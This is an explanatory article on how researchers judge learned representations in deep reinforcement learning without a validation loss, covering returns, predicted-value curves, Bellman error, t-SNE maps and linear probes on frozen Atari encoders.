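# Assessing learned representations in reinforcement learning without a validation loss

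## What a representation is in reinforcement learning and why no score settles its quality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a game's screen, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that the agent collects more reward.

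Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so the quantity that matters is the return, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from time $t$ onward as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the return, and the same reward five steps ahead adds 0.59, so an agent that reaches its goal sooner scores higher. A value function is the network's estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from a state and an action.

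The early layers of an agent's network turn the raw observation into a shorter list of numbers, and the remaining layers turn that list into actions or value estimates. The list is the representation, its entries are the features, and the part of the network that computes them is the encoder. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) built a network that took in four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and reduced them to 256 features, from which a linear layer computed a value for each available action. Researchers can train an encoder from reward together with the rest of the network, or beforehand from unlabelled experience. They can then freeze it, which means they stop updating its weights, and train a new policy on top. If the encoder produces the same numbers for two situations that call for different actions, no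 policy on top of it can respond to the difference.

### Why held-out accuracy has no counterpart

Someone who trains a network to sort photographs of cats and dogs sets aside a few thousand labelled photographs and later counts how many the network sorts correctly. For similar photographs, this count measures what the person wants from the network, which is accurate sorting.

An agent gathers its own data, and what it has learned so far affects which data it gathers next. For this reason, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, see no clear analogue of the split between training and test data. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent that currently gives moving left the highest estimated value will next train mostly on samples from the left-hand side, and if it comes to prefer moving right, its data will shift to the right too. Unlike the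 label on a photograph, the training targets also change as the network's weights change. Mnih and colleagues' algorithm trains each value estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, which comes from an earlier version of the same network.

Researchers should still measure return, but it depends on the encoder, the policy on top of it, the exploration that supplied the data, and luck. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN (deep Q-network, the algorithm behind the Atari network) many times on a small control problem called Mountain Car. The average of about 425 steps to reach the goal described few of the runs well, since the most common result was about 500 steps and some runs needed only 250. Researchers who compare two encoders by return have to detect the difference between them despite variation like this.

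### The losses that do exist

Reinforcement learning networks train by reducing a loss, often several at once, but none of the usual losses measures whether the features are good. People sometimes describe this problem by saying that reinforcement learning has no loss, which isn't literally true.

Value-based methods reduce the temporal-difference error, the gap between a value estimate and its moving target. This gap can be small even when the estimate and the target are both wrong. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, use a loss that multiplies the log-probability of each action taken by the return that went with it, averages the results and flips the sign. On data from the current policy, descending the gradient of this loss leads toward higher return, but that connection is gone after a single update. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy optimization chapter of its Spinning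 Up course, cautions readers who see the loss fall that "The loss function means nothing."

Self-supervised losses train the encoder without any reward, for example by making the features at one moment predictive of the features some steps later. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, proved that an encoder can reach the best possible score on this objective and still be inadequate for the task. Their counterexample has four states and two actions. Two of the states lead to the same pair of next states with the actions swapped, so the action that reaches the reward from one state misses it from the other. If the data contain both actions equally often, both states lead to the same futures with the same probabilities, so the encoder can merge them without lowering its score. The policy they computed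 on the merged features earned 0.5, compared with 1.0 on the original states.

Another common objective, recovering the action from the features before and after it, lets the encoder drop whatever the agent cannot control, even when reward depends on it. Of the three objectives that Rakelly and colleagues analysed, only predicting the next features from the current features and the action together preserves the necessary information for every possible reward. The proof of this assumes that the data cover every state and that the encoder attains the exact maximum of the objective. It also guarantees only that the necessary information survives, and most people mean more than that when they call a representation good.

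### Four questions and a lamp above a door

"A good representation" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next:

1. Is the information that the task requires present in the features?
2. Can a simple learner read it from them?
3. Does the policy use it?
4. Does that use hold under distribution shift, that is, when the situations in testing differ from those in training?

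For example, a robot might have to reach an exit door at one of ten places along the far wall of a room. The door's place changes from episode to episode, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door. In every training room, a lamp hangs directly above the door. One encoder turns the camera image into the door's position, a number from 1 to 10, while another outputs the lamp's position instead. Both also output the robot's position. A policy trained on either encoder's output learns to walk to the place with that number, and both policies earn the same return. Because the lamp is always above the door, the two encoders output identical numbers for every training image, so any statistic a researcher computes from those numbers alone is also identical.

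Whether features contain the door's position depends on the range of situations considered as well as on the encoder. In the training rooms, both sets of features contain it, because the lamp's position determines the door's. Rakelly and colleagues call features sufficient if the best policy acts the same way in any two states that the encoder gives the same features. The lamp encoder meets this condition as long as the lamp stays above the door. Once the lamp can hang anywhere, a room with the lamp at 3 and the door at 7 produces the same features as a room with the lamp at 3 and the door at 9, even though the two rooms need different paths.

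Suppose a third encoder stores the door's position in a shuffled code, where place 1 becomes 7, place 2 becomes 4, and so on. The code loses no information, and a lookup table could undo it, but a linear predictor could not. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the same point with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which reveal the opponent's plans to a reader with unlimited computation but are nearly useless to one with ordinary means. The paper's measure of usable information is how much the best predictor in a family chosen in advance improves when it receives the features. For linear predictors under squared error, this is proportional to the R² of a linear regression.

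A representation in a real agent can contain much more information than a learner can readily use. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) defines a good representation as one that transfers. The researchers trained agents to reach one goal in a small maze, froze their encoders, and used them to train new agents to reach other goals. With a nonlinear value function, agents using the best encoders learned faster than agents trained from scratch. With a linear value function, the researchers could not get successful transfer, though they report trying hard.

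Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, report a starker case. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a chosen spot in a large maze, and its observation already included its coordinates. Adding 256 sines and cosines of those coordinates, which carry no new information, raised the success rate from 32 to 84 percent. A wider policy network made no difference and rescaling the coordinates cut success to 7 percent, so neither network size nor choice of units explains the improvement. Sakib and colleagues leave the precise mechanism open, and the benefit did not carry over to manipulation tasks.

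Features can be hard to learn from even when the best action is easy to read from them. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) constructed problems where a linear rule on the features picks the best action in every state, with a margin, yet an agent still needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length. One interpretation is that the agent needs so many because it does not know in advance which states require accurate predictions. These are worst cases, but they do mean that when a new policy fails to learn on top of a frozen encoder, the encoder may not be at fault.

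A representation can contain information that the policy does not use. Suppose a fourth encoder outputs both the door's position and the lamp's. A policy on top can rely on either number, and the training reward is the same either way. A predictor trained to recover the door's position from these features will succeed every time, even if the policy multiplies that number by zero. To find out whether the policy uses the door's position, a researcher has to change that number inside the network, leave the lamp's number alone, and watch whether the robot changes course.

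Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated the problem in language networks. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A small classifier could still recover the tense of new sentences from the encoders' features. For one type of encoder, the classifier was 83 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and it did no better with encoders trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When they started with random vectors instead, accuracy was about 61 percent.

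Sakib and colleagues report a parallel case in reinforcement learning. Their maze agents also receive a code for the goal, which in its ideal form lists the exact shortest-path distances between the goal and 256 landmarks. Success in the large maze was 30.0 percent with this code and 31.9 percent with random numbers that merely identify the goal's cell, a difference well within the noise. The policy apparently used the exact distances for little beyond identifying that cell.

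Then somebody moves the lamp. The policy on the door encoder behaves as before, but the policy on the lamp encoder goes to the spot under the lamp and gets no reward. The lamp was a shortcut, a cue that predicted reward in training but that the designers did not mean the robot to rely on. This is a simple example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. If the encoder outputs the positions of both the door and the lamp, retraining the policy in rooms with displaced lamps is enough to fix the problem. If it outputs only the lamp's position, the encoder itself has to change.

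Similarly, trained networks can earn equal returns with different representations. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks with the same architecture on one maze, the first with DQN and the second with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method. Both solved it. The DQN network gave similar features to states in equivalent positions within the maze's symmetric layout, while the PPO network gave similar features to states that share a best action. In Atari games, DQN networks gained more than PPO networks from earlier training on a different game, and their returns held up better when the screens were rotated. The transfer results average only three runs, and the agents went on learning under the new conditions, so the comparison does not show that the features caused the difference.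 Outside reinforcement learning, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show two networks that draw the same picture of a skull with radically different internal structure. They hypothesize, but have not yet shown, that such differences impair generalization in large models.

### Stand-ins for a missing measurement

Nobody can measure representation quality directly, so researchers use proxies. Echchahed and Castro divide these by whether they require the environment's true state, such as the door's coordinates in the simulator. Without the true state, researchers can compare returns, look at which observations are neighbours in feature space, or compute statistics such as effective rank (roughly, how many directions the features really vary in). They can also train a linear probe on frozen features to predict reward or an expert's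 action, or perturb parts of the input and map the effect on the output. With the true state, they can probe for the state variables, check whether neighbours in feature space are also neighbours in the world, and test whether separate features track separate factors. *World Discovery Models* (2019) notes that probing for the true state is possible only in artificial or controlled environments, where the experimenter has that state and the agent does not. Return remains the most common proxy, as it was in the overview *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018).

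## Reward curves, predicted values and t-SNE maps in the first Atari agents

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind had to follow DQN's training without a validation set. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of seven Atari games and tracked the game score and the network's own value estimates during training. In 2015 the DeepMind team published a larger version of DQN, tested on 49 games, and added a two-dimensional map of the features in the last hidden layer. Later researchers adopted all three methods, each of which has weaknesses that took some years to document.

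### How DeepMind followed training

Mnih and colleagues periodically measured the agent's score by letting it play for 10,000 steps, with a 5 percent chance of a random action at each step, and averaging the total reward per game. The curves for Breakout and Seaquest were so noisy that the agent hardly seemed to improve steadily. The researchers explained that a small change in the weights can greatly change which states the policy visits. In Breakout, for example, a paddle that arrives slightly late misses the ball, and the agent sees different states from then on.

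They wanted a steadier measure, so before training they ran a random policy and saved a fixed set of states $S$. At each check, the network estimated the value of every action in each saved state, and the researchers averaged the highest estimates:

$$\bar{Q} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max_a Q(s,a)$$

This average rose smoothly in all seven games, and no network diverged. Mnih and colleagues took these results as a sign that training was stable, even though no theorem guaranteed it. This modest conclusion concerns the training process more than the features.

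They also tracked the value estimate through 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine shooting game. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. The 2015 paper has a similar trace for Pong. As the ball approached, the estimated value of moving up stayed high while the value of moving down fell to −0.9, close to the −1 for losing the point. These traces are some evidence about the features, because the value estimates could respond to the enemy or the ball only if the features carried information about them. But the traces cover only a few frames, which the researchers picked.

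The DeepMind team made the map from Space Invaders screens, taken from 30 minutes of human play and two hours of the agent's play. They recorded the last hidden layer's output for each screen, then used t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) to plot each screen as a point in two dimensions. The human and agent points had similar structure and fell into overlapping clusters, which the team took to suggest that the network's features generalize to data from policies other than its own.

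### Scores that depend on the seed

As the Mountain Car runs showed, two runs of one algorithm can turn out very differently. Researchers start each run with a different random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. Patterson and colleagues distinguish the agent, a single trained individual, from the algorithm, the process that produces agents, and compare the two to a rat and its subspecies. Agents from one algorithm differ in their initial weights and in the experience they gather. One agent is therefore too little evidence to characterize an algorithm, just as one rat in a maze is too little to characterize a subspecies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote."

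The evidence needed for a claim about features depends on whether the claim is about an algorithm or one agent. Someone who proposes a new loss for training encoders is making a claim about an algorithm and needs many runs to support it. If the question is instead about one agent with a particular frozen encoder, an average over other runs is only weak evidence.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much scores depend on the random seed in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows the agent two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on it used three or five runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a lab with less computing power would have reported. They rescaled scores so that a random agent gets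 0 and an average human gets 1, and took the median over games, as was usual. The median varied so much that reliable estimates needed 50 to 100 runs, and the medians from two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20 percent.

An agent could also score zero on nearly half the games without affecting the median. The mean, by contrast, can be dominated by a single game. Two well-known algorithms have rescaled scores above 50 on James Bond, which adds more than 0.9 to their means in a 55-game benchmark, almost as much as playing every game at human level would.

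Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean. With 10 runs on each of 26 games, the researcher sorts the 260 scores, drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65, and averages the other 130. For a confidence interval, the researcher draws 10 runs per game at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the interquartile mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. This procedure, the stratified bootstrap, worked well with 10 runs per game, but with three it gave intervals that were too narrow. Patterson and colleagues also favour bootstrap intervals as the default.

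The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of the scores, which may come from the games where an encoder misses something important. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also plot the fraction of runs that exceed each score, so that failures remain visible.

Patterson and colleagues prefer to give each agent a fixed number of steps rather than episodes, because episodes vary in length. If agents are compared by episode, one that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode may look like a fast learner in its second, compared with one that finished its first episode in 100 steps.

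Reporting a maximum instead of an average can reverse a conclusion about representation learning. Mnih and colleagues listed both for DQN, and on Q*bert the best episode scored 4,500 against an average of 1,952. CURL, one of the five algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues compared, adds a self-supervised loss that trains the encoder to give similar features to different crops of the same image. Its published median was higher than that of DER, a tuned descendant of DQN without any such loss. But CURL's evaluation took a maximum, and when Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results. Their own runs strongly favour DER, so CURL's published lead was an artefact of the scoring and not evidence of better features.

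Careful statistics establish only how well an algorithm scores under the training conditions. An Atari agent can score well by relying on a shortcut. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) note that policies with high scores can struggle in very similar environments. They examined this by switching games to alternative modes.

### Predicted values that run too high

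DeepMind's predicted-value curves are smooth partly because the researchers computed them on a fixed set of saved states, which removes the noise that comes from visiting different states. A random policy collected those states, and it averaged 1.2 points in Breakout against 168 for the trained agent, so the set can include few of the positions that a skilled player reaches. Training replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so the value estimates are in different units from the game score. Comparing the two curves does not show whether the predictions are accurate.

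DQN's predicted values can also be expected to be too high, because its training target uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. Suppose four actions are all truly worth 10, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four averages 10.6, because the highest estimate is usually one that is too high. With $m$ actions the average excess is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, so with 18 actions, the most in any of DeepMind's seven games, it is about 0.9. The inflated number then becomes part of the target for the state before, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how the bias spreads backwards through states in this way.

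Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compared DQN's predicted values with the returns its agents actually earned. They trained DQN on six games with six seeds each, then ran the finished agents and computed the discounted return from every state they visited. Unbiased predictions would match these returns at the end of training. DQN's predictions were consistently higher, and in two games they were so much higher that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Scores in those two games dropped when the overestimation set in. The researchers found some overestimation in all 49 games.

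To reduce overestimation, Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network but takes its value from an older copy. If the current network overestimates an action by chance, the older copy is less likely to overestimate it too. The predictions came much closer to the actual returns, and scores rose on several games, so at least some of the overestimation had been hurting performance.

Predicted value can therefore rise smoothly while play gets worse. Van Hasselt and colleagues also point out that uniform overestimation need not hurt a policy. If a network adds 50 to the value of every action, for example, the best action stays the same. Errors matter when they change the ranking of actions, and the average predicted value over states doesn't show whether they do. Comparing predictions with actual returns is a much better check, but it requires running the policy, which brings back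 the noise that Mnih and colleagues were trying to avoid.

### Why a small training loss is no substitute

The training loss is available at every step and costs nothing extra to record. Its weakness is easiest to see in an environment with a single state that leads back to itself and pays a reward of 1 each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

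If the network's estimate is 150, the training target is $1 + 0.99 \times 150 = 149.5$. The temporal-difference error is only 0.5, although the estimate is 50 too high. If each update replaced the estimate with its target, it would take 69 updates to reduce the overestimate from 50 to 25.

Random rewards make the loss even harder to interpret. If the reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the true value is still 100, but a network that estimates it exactly misses its target by 1 every time, so its average squared error is 1. The estimate of 150 has an average squared error of 1.25, which is only 0.25 higher even though the estimate is 50 too high.

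Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, analysed the problem in general. The Bellman error is the temporal-difference error averaged over the randomness in what happens next. If $\Delta$ is the value error, the gap between the estimate and the true value, then the Bellman error $\epsilon$ is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$$

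where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. When neighbouring states have similar value errors, the two terms nearly cancel, which is what happens in the looping state. When the errors alternate in sign, the terms add up. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the average size of the Bellman error along the policy's path is $C$, the average size of the value error can be anything from $C/(1+\gamma)$ to $C/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a Bellman error of 1, that means anything from about 0.5 to 100.

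This loose connection disappears when the data have gaps. Suppose no state ever gives a reward, so every true value is 0, and the data contain a single transition, from state A to state B. With a discount factor of 0.99, a network that values A at 99 and B at 100 has a Bellman error of zero on these data, since $99 = 0.99 \times 100$. The Bellman error misses the mistake in B's value because the data contain no transition that starts in B.

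The same thing happened in standard simulated-robot tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues took a fully trained policy and learned its value function from a fixed dataset. One method minimized the Bellman error directly. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, trained each estimate toward a target from an earlier version of the network, as DQN does. The results below are for data from a slightly noisy version of the policy, with a 10 percent chance of a random action. The value errors are fractions of the average true value, and the Bellman errors are mean squares.

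| Task | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Hopper | 3.50 | 0.47 | 17.56 | 0.03 |
| Walker2d | 2.10 | 0.37 | 88.75 | 0.04 |
| Ant | 5.36 | 0.81 | 838.39 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |

In all five tasks, the method with the lower Bellman error of the two had less accurate values. On Humanoid, its Bellman error was 260 times smaller but its value error was 23 times larger.

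### Held-out error as a guide to model selection

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, viewed temporal-difference error more favourably, provided it is measured on transitions kept out of training. They studied why agents often get worse when they make more weight updates per step of experience. Their agents used soft actor-critic, which trains a value function and a policy together, on simulated control tasks where the input is the body's physical state rather than an image.

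To rule out differences in exploration, the researchers recorded the data from one successful agent and trained new agents on it, with 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step. More updates still hurt performance, even after they shuffled the recording to keep the data distribution steady. They then tested which measurement best identified the agent with the highest return. Perfect selection would give an average rank of 1 out of 4, and random selection would give 2.5. On the fish-swim task, where extra updates did the most harm, selecting by held-out error gave an average rank of 1.36, while selecting by training error gave 2.44, hardly better than chance.

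Over seven tasks, the advantage of held-out error nearly disappears. Its average rank is 1.61, compared with 1.70 for training error, with standard errors of about 0.05. If fish-swim is one of the seven and all count equally, training error did slightly better on the other six, with an average rank of 1.58 against 1.65 for held-out error. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence for held-out error as a general selection rule than the fish-swim result suggests.

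A second experiment also supports it. Li and colleagues trained five agents side by side, each with a different method of limiting overfitting, and let the agent with the lowest held-out error choose the actions. Over 13 tasks and eight seeds, this scheme ranked 3.15 on average among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best single method. It failed on one task, acrobot-swingup, where it settled on a worse method.

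All five agents had to learn from the same pool of experience. Temporal-difference error grows with the size of the rewards, so if each agent collected its own data, the agent that earned the least would tend to have the lowest error. In the extreme case, the robot that has to reach a door never gets there and never receives a reward. A network that outputs zero for every state then has no error on held-out data, even if its encoder gives every image the same features.

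The two sets of results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared variants of one algorithm on shared data and judged them by return, while Fujimoto and colleagues compared different algorithms and judged them by the accuracy of their values. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that, for the direct method tested on data from the policy itself, Bellman error and value error correlated strongly, at 0.74 to 0.99 depending on the task. On data from the slightly noisy policy, the correlation was negative in all five tasks. Held-out error seems a reasonable way to choose among similar algorithms trained on the same data, but a poor way to compare encoders from different training methods, which is the comparison people usually want to make.

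### What a t-SNE map leaves out

Unlike a score or a loss, a t-SNE map starts from the features themselves. The algorithm first turns distances between feature vectors into probabilities. For points $x_i$ and $x_j$, the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

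The algorithm adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The researcher chooses this number, called the perplexity. The algorithm then scatters the points on a plane, computes probabilities in a similar way from their distances there, and moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as it can.

A t-SNE map depends on choices that have nothing to do with the encoder. A low perplexity can break a smooth cloud of points into clumps, even when the data are pure noise. Because t-SNE adapts its kernel widths to local density, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. Distant pairs have probabilities near zero, so the gaps between clusters carry little information. A different starting arrangement can also produce a different map. A cluster is more believable if it persists across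 several perplexities and starting arrangements.

Even a stable cluster may have little to do with training. Successive game screens look almost alike, so nearly any encoder, including an untrained one, will give them similar features, and t-SNE will place them close together. A researcher can check for this by mapping the same screens using an untrained network's features or the raw pixels.

Two groups of screens can form clearly separate clusters in a t-SNE map even if the difference between them has no effect on what the agent does. The linear output layer of the 2013 network turned 256 features into at most 18 action values, so the features can change in at least 238 independent directions without altering any action's value. t-SNE measures distance in all 256 dimensions alike, so it also separates screens that differ only in those directions.

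Neighbouring points may also represent screens that call for different actions. In Seaquest, a player who surfaces refills the submarine's air if they have collected a diver and loses a life if they haven't, and the two situations differ by only a few pixels. If the encoder gives those pixels little weight, the two kinds of screen will lie side by side on a map that looks well organized.

Researchers often colour each point in a t-SNE map by its predicted value, and neighbouring points usually have similar colours. Echchahed and Castro list similar values for nearby points among the properties of a good representation, but in DQN's last hidden layer this similarity comes largely from the architecture. The values are weighted sums of the layer's features, so two screens with nearly identical features must have nearly identical values, whether or not those values are correct, unless the weights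 are very large.

The overlap between human and agent play in Space Invaders may also have a simple explanation. The screens look much the same whoever is playing, so an encoder that gives similar features to similar screens would produce the overlap even if the agent could not play well from the human player's positions. A more direct test is to start the agent from positions that human experts have reached and record its score, as van Hasselt and colleagues did in their evaluation of Double DQN.

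## Probes on frozen Atari encoders

A probe is a small predictor trained to recover a quantity that the features ought to contain, which makes it a more direct check than a t-SNE map. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the features. Atari researchers have mostly used probes on encoders that were trained on recorded play without reward and then frozen. Such an encoder has no game score of its own, so getting scores requires training many new agents on top of it. Training a probe takes minutes, which makes it a useful substitute if the encoders with the best probe scores also produce the best agents.

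### Redrawn screens as a test of features

Autoencoders are a simple way to learn features without reward. The encoder compresses a screen into a few numbers, a decoder redraws the screen from those numbers, and training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and redrawn pixels. Researchers can compute this error on held-out screens without labels, so it looks like the validation loss that reinforcement learning lacks.

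However, the error gives every pixel the same weight, and the most important object in a game may cover only a few pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a white ball covers 8 of the 33,600 pixels of a black screen. A redrawn screen that omits the ball but is otherwise perfect has a summed squared error of 8. A second redrawn screen that shows the ball correctly but makes every background pixel 0.02 too bright, which is hardly visible, has an error of about 13.4. The screen without the ball has the lower error, even though a player needs to see the ball to play Pong.

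Tupper and Neshatian (2020), in *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari*, compared how well autoencoders redrew game screens with how well probes could predict object positions from the learned features. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on Asteroids, Boxing, Ms Pacman and Pong, with between 10 and 100 features, and used probes with one hidden layer. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position, and negative for anything worse. In Pong, the simplest autoencoder still redrew the ball clearly with only 10 features, but the probe scores were drastically lower than with more features. In Boxing, all the autoencoders redrew both boxers accurately, yet R² never rose much above 0.6. Two kinds of autoencoder redrew Boxing's clock and game scores equally badly, but the probes recovered the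 values far better from one of them.

If a decoder can redraw the boxers in the right places, the features must contain their positions. The low R² therefore means the positions are hard to read, and Tupper and Neshatian suggest the features were too compressed for the probe. A policy network can have more layers than the probe, so it may not have the same difficulty. The comparison is a little uneven, because the researchers judged the redrawn screens by eye, while the probe scores come from 10,000 test frames per game.

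### Game variables read from memory

The labels for these probes came from an earlier paper, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019). Atari 2600 games store quantities such as the ball's position in the console's 128 bytes of memory. The researchers used annotated source code to identify which bytes hold which quantities, and labelled 308 variables in 22 games. Software can then label every frame with the true values.

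The researchers froze each encoder and trained a separate linear probe for every variable on 35,000 frames, with 10,000 more for testing. Every encoder had the same architecture and produced 256 features. Each variable was stored as a byte, which can take 256 values, so each probe chose among 256 classes. The researchers removed variables that hardly varied and made sure that no test frame also appeared in training. They report F1 scores, which combine how often a probe is right when it predicts a value with the share of that value's occurrences it finds, and have a maximum of 1.

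The table gives the results on frames from an agent that acted at random. The untrained encoder has random weights. Pixel prediction trains the encoder to predict the next screen. CPC (contrastive predictive coding) and ST-DIM (spatiotemporal deep infomax) train the encoder to pick out the true later screen from a set of others. ST-DIM, which Anand and colleagues introduced, does this patch by patch. The supervised encoder learned from the labels, so its scores indicate roughly how high the others could go.

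| Variables | Always the commonest value | Untrained | Variational autoencoder | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects' positions | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects' positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
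| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mean over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The untrained encoder's mean score of 0.44 is three times the score from always guessing the most common value, and higher than the variational autoencoder's. A probe score therefore means little without a score from an untrained network of the same architecture to compare it with. On small objects, the variational autoencoder did no better than random weights, as expected if its loss hardly penalizes omitting a ball from the reconstruction.

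Self-supervised losses that do not require reconstructing pixels have a different weakness. Boxing shows a clock, and an encoder trained to identify the next screen can do so almost perfectly from the clock alone. The probes recovered the clock from CPC's features with an F1 of 0.79, but the player's horizontal and vertical positions with only 0.19 and 0.04. Pixel prediction showed the opposite pattern, with 0.27 for the clock and 0.54 and 0.43 for the positions, because the boxers cover many more pixels than the digits. CPC's result is a practical case similar to Rakelly and colleagues' counterexample, in which an encoder satisfied its training objective but lacked information the task required.

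With 256 classes, placing the ball one pixel off counts as just as wrong as placing it a hundred pixels off, which is why Tupper and Neshatian switched to regression for positions. The averages also give the clock and score as much weight as the player's position, although a policy may need some of these far more than others. Most importantly, Anand and colleagues did not train agents on the encoders, so their results cannot show whether a higher F1 leads to better play.

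### Predicting reward and expert actions

*Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested that connection. It also replaced the memory labels, which exist only for certain games, with two targets available in most reinforcement learning problems: whether the current state brings a reward, and which action an expert takes there.

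For the reward probe, the loss is

$$L_{\text{reward}}(\psi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{T \in D}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(o,r)\in T}\mathrm{BCE}\big(\mathbb{1}[r>0],\ \ell_\psi(\mathrm{Enc}(o))\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of recorded trajectories $T$, $o$ is an observation and $r$ is its reward. $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the frozen encoder and $\ell_\psi$ is a linear layer with weights $\psi$. Training changes only $\psi$. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. When the size of the reward matters, a second version penalizes the distance between the predicted and actual reward.

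The loss for the action probe has the same form, with the expert's action $a$ as the target:

$$L_{\text{action}}(\psi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{T \in D}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(o,a)\in T}\mathrm{CE}\big(a,\ \ell_\psi(\mathrm{Enc}(o))\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy over all available actions. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a variant that puts more weight on frames the probe predicts poorly.

The stated reason for the reward probe is that predicting reward is similar to predicting value. When the discount factor is 0, the return is just the immediate reward. If a linear probe cannot predict even this reward from the features, it would presumably predict later rewards poorly too.

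All the frames came from a public archive of DQN's training on nine games. The encoders learned from 1.5 million frames from a weak, partly trained agent. The reward probe used 100,000 frames from near the start of DQN's training, and the action probe used the last 100,000, when DQN was skilled enough to count as the expert. Each probe was tested on a fifth of its frames. Only 1.5 percent of the early Seaquest frames have a positive reward, so a probe that always predicts "no reward" would be 98.5 percent accurate. Its F1 would be 0, so Zhang and colleagues report F1, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

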